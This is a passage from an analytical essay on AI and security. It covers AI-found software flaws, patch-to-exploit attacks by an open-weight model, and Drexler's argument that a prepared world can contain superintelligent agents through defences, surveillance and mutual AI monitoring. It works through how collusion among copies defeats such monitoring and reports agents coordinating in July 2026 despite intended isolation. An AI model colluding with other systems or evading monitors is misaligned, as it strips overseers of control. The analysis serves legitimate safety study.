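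Some defenders use such systems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software weaknesses in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had early access to that model and used it to find and fix bugs. The timing makes it likely that AI contributed substantially, though it doesn't prove that AI found most of the weaknesses.

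Finding a weakness in software doesn't protect users until they install the fix. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users. The attacks worked against six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each. A published fix shows attackers where the weakness is, so producing fixes faster can increase the danger if installing them takes as long as before.

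Access rules can also leave out some of the people who need protection. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports security researchers' complaints that the limits on Daybreak's tier for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. In the same article, Papadatos, a critic of open release, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

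AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. If the gap is six months, a bank that installs fixes within a week has plenty of time, but a hospital that needs eight months to replace an old system will still be vulnerable when attackers get the same abilities, even though defenders had access to a better model first.

### Why ability is not the same as power

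Drexler objects to how writers on AI risk reason from what a system can do to what it could do against opposition. Bostrom lists several "superpowers" that a superintelligence might have, such as hacking, strategic planning and developing technology. By his definition, an agent has a superpower only if it is substantially better at that task than the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can have each superpower at a time.

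Drexler calls abilities that are enormous by present standards "supercapabilities". Any superintelligent system would have them, but they would give it a superpower only if nobody else had comparable abilities. For instance, a program that could break into any of today's computers might achieve nothing in a world where equally good programs had already fixed the computers' security flaws.

The leads in the earlier table show when this distinction matters. Suppose the rest of the world runs 100 times as many AI systems as the leader, and that their abilities add up. If the leader's systems are twice as capable as the others, the rest of the world still has 50 times the leader's total ability. If they are 1,024 times as capable, the leader has about ten times as much ability as everyone else combined. Adding up abilities may understate the leader's advantage, because many weaker systems may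 never find what one better system could, and a divided world may fail to act together.

### How defenders might contain an agent

Drexler argues that a well-prepared world could live safely alongside superintelligent agents that didn't share its values. He expects capable services to exist before such agents do, which would give people time to use the services for defence. He describes a sequence of preparations:

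1. AI systems compete to find possible attacks and defences, mostly in simulation.
2. People install the successful defences before a dangerous agent exists, with far more computing and physical resources than they expect to need.
3. Surveillance keeps track of the physical resources that untrusted agents or people could use in an attack.
4. Security systems block threats before they become serious.

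In his view, the simulations should favour the attackers, and defenders should need a large margin of extra resources to be considered safe, so he doesn't rely on the two sides being equally strong. The security systems also don't need to control everything people do. Crude systems might have to limit everyone's resources strictly, but he expects better ones to manage with milder measures.

Drexler points to an existing operating system with mathematically proven security properties, which is a good reason to doubt that a more intelligent attacker can always hack into a system. But a proof covers only the software and properties it describes. An agent might still trick an employee, exploit a different program or damage the hardware.

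His argument also requires AI systems that can watch each other. Since developers can run many differently trained copies of any design, he expects a dangerous system to exist alongside others of similar ability. Some could check its work or look for signs of an attack. This works only if the systems don't cooperate against the people relying on them, and Drexler considers such collusion fragile and easy to disrupt.

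He could be right, but his view depends on how independently the systems decide. Suppose ten systems must keep a plot secret, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is only about 11%. If they are all copies of one model and always make the same decision, the chance is 80%. Diverse systems are therefore much safer monitors than copies, but laboratories currently use many copies. In July 2026, agents acted together even though their developer had meant to keep them isolated, which counts against the view that collusion is easily disrupted.

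### When attack is cheaper or the leader keeps its services

Preparation may not be enough if attacking is much cheaper than defending. OpenAI's search for weaknesses in Linux reportedly cost $1.2 million and covered 948 potential problems, or about $1,270 each. Each attack on Firefox cost about $1,000, which is close, but an attacker may need only one weakness while the defender has to repair them all. The comparison is rough because the two figures describe different kinds of work.

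Software defenders have a big advantage because a single repair can protect millions of computers at almost no extra cost. Defenders in some other areas don't have this advantage. An attacker would need to make a dangerous virus only once, but a vaccine has to reach each person separately. Even if AI designed the vaccine in an afternoon, people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it. Drexler would reply that defenders should build the factories and detection systems in advance. This seems right, but building them takes years and money, and a fast takeoff might leave only months.

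The preparations also require people to agree. Drexler assumes that civilisation could devote enormous resources to a goal this important, and that nobody would oppose the effort. But a country might see a rival's defensive system as preparation for war, or refuse surveillance that a rival controlled. He acknowledges that his sketch raises more questions than it answers, including what kind of constitutional order could supervise such powerful security services.

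The leading developer could also cause problems by withholding its services. Restricted access can help defenders when the developer gives trusted teams a better model than attackers have, as OpenAI and Google did, but it leaves everyone dependent on the developer's choices. If the developer, or an agent in control of its computers, became the threat, the rest of the world would have to defend itself with older systems. This might be a modest handicap at today's rate of progress, but it could make defense hopeless if progress were ten times faster.

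### Centralisation without a self-modifying agent

Drexler accepts that this could happen. He thinks automated research is compatible with many independent developers, and he wrote when research was spread across many groups. But large companies benefit from private tools and huge amounts of computing power. If those tools improved quickly and each generation helped build the next, the gaps between developers could become so wide that a single developer had the strongest abilities.

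The leader would have no particular reason to combine its systems into one agent. According to Drexler, the number of organisations doing the research, how closely their tools fit together, and how they divide up the tasks are largely separate matters. One company could own every leading AI service and still have thousands of systems with limited jobs. Ten companies could also each build a single self-modifying agent without any of them ever getting ahead.

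So even if he is right that services make self-modifying agents unnecessary, power may not stay divided. A company or government with a large enough lead in services could have a decisive strategic advantage, and its leaders would decide how to use it.

Drexler sees a policy choice between concentrating the strongest abilities in one place, which could make them easier to control, and dividing them among organisations that need each other, which could make it harder for any of them to act in secret. For example, if one company trained the models, another owned the chips and a third ran the safety tests, none could start a large training run alone. This arrangement would probably have to be in place before one of them got far ahead, because a clear leader would have less reason to accept it.
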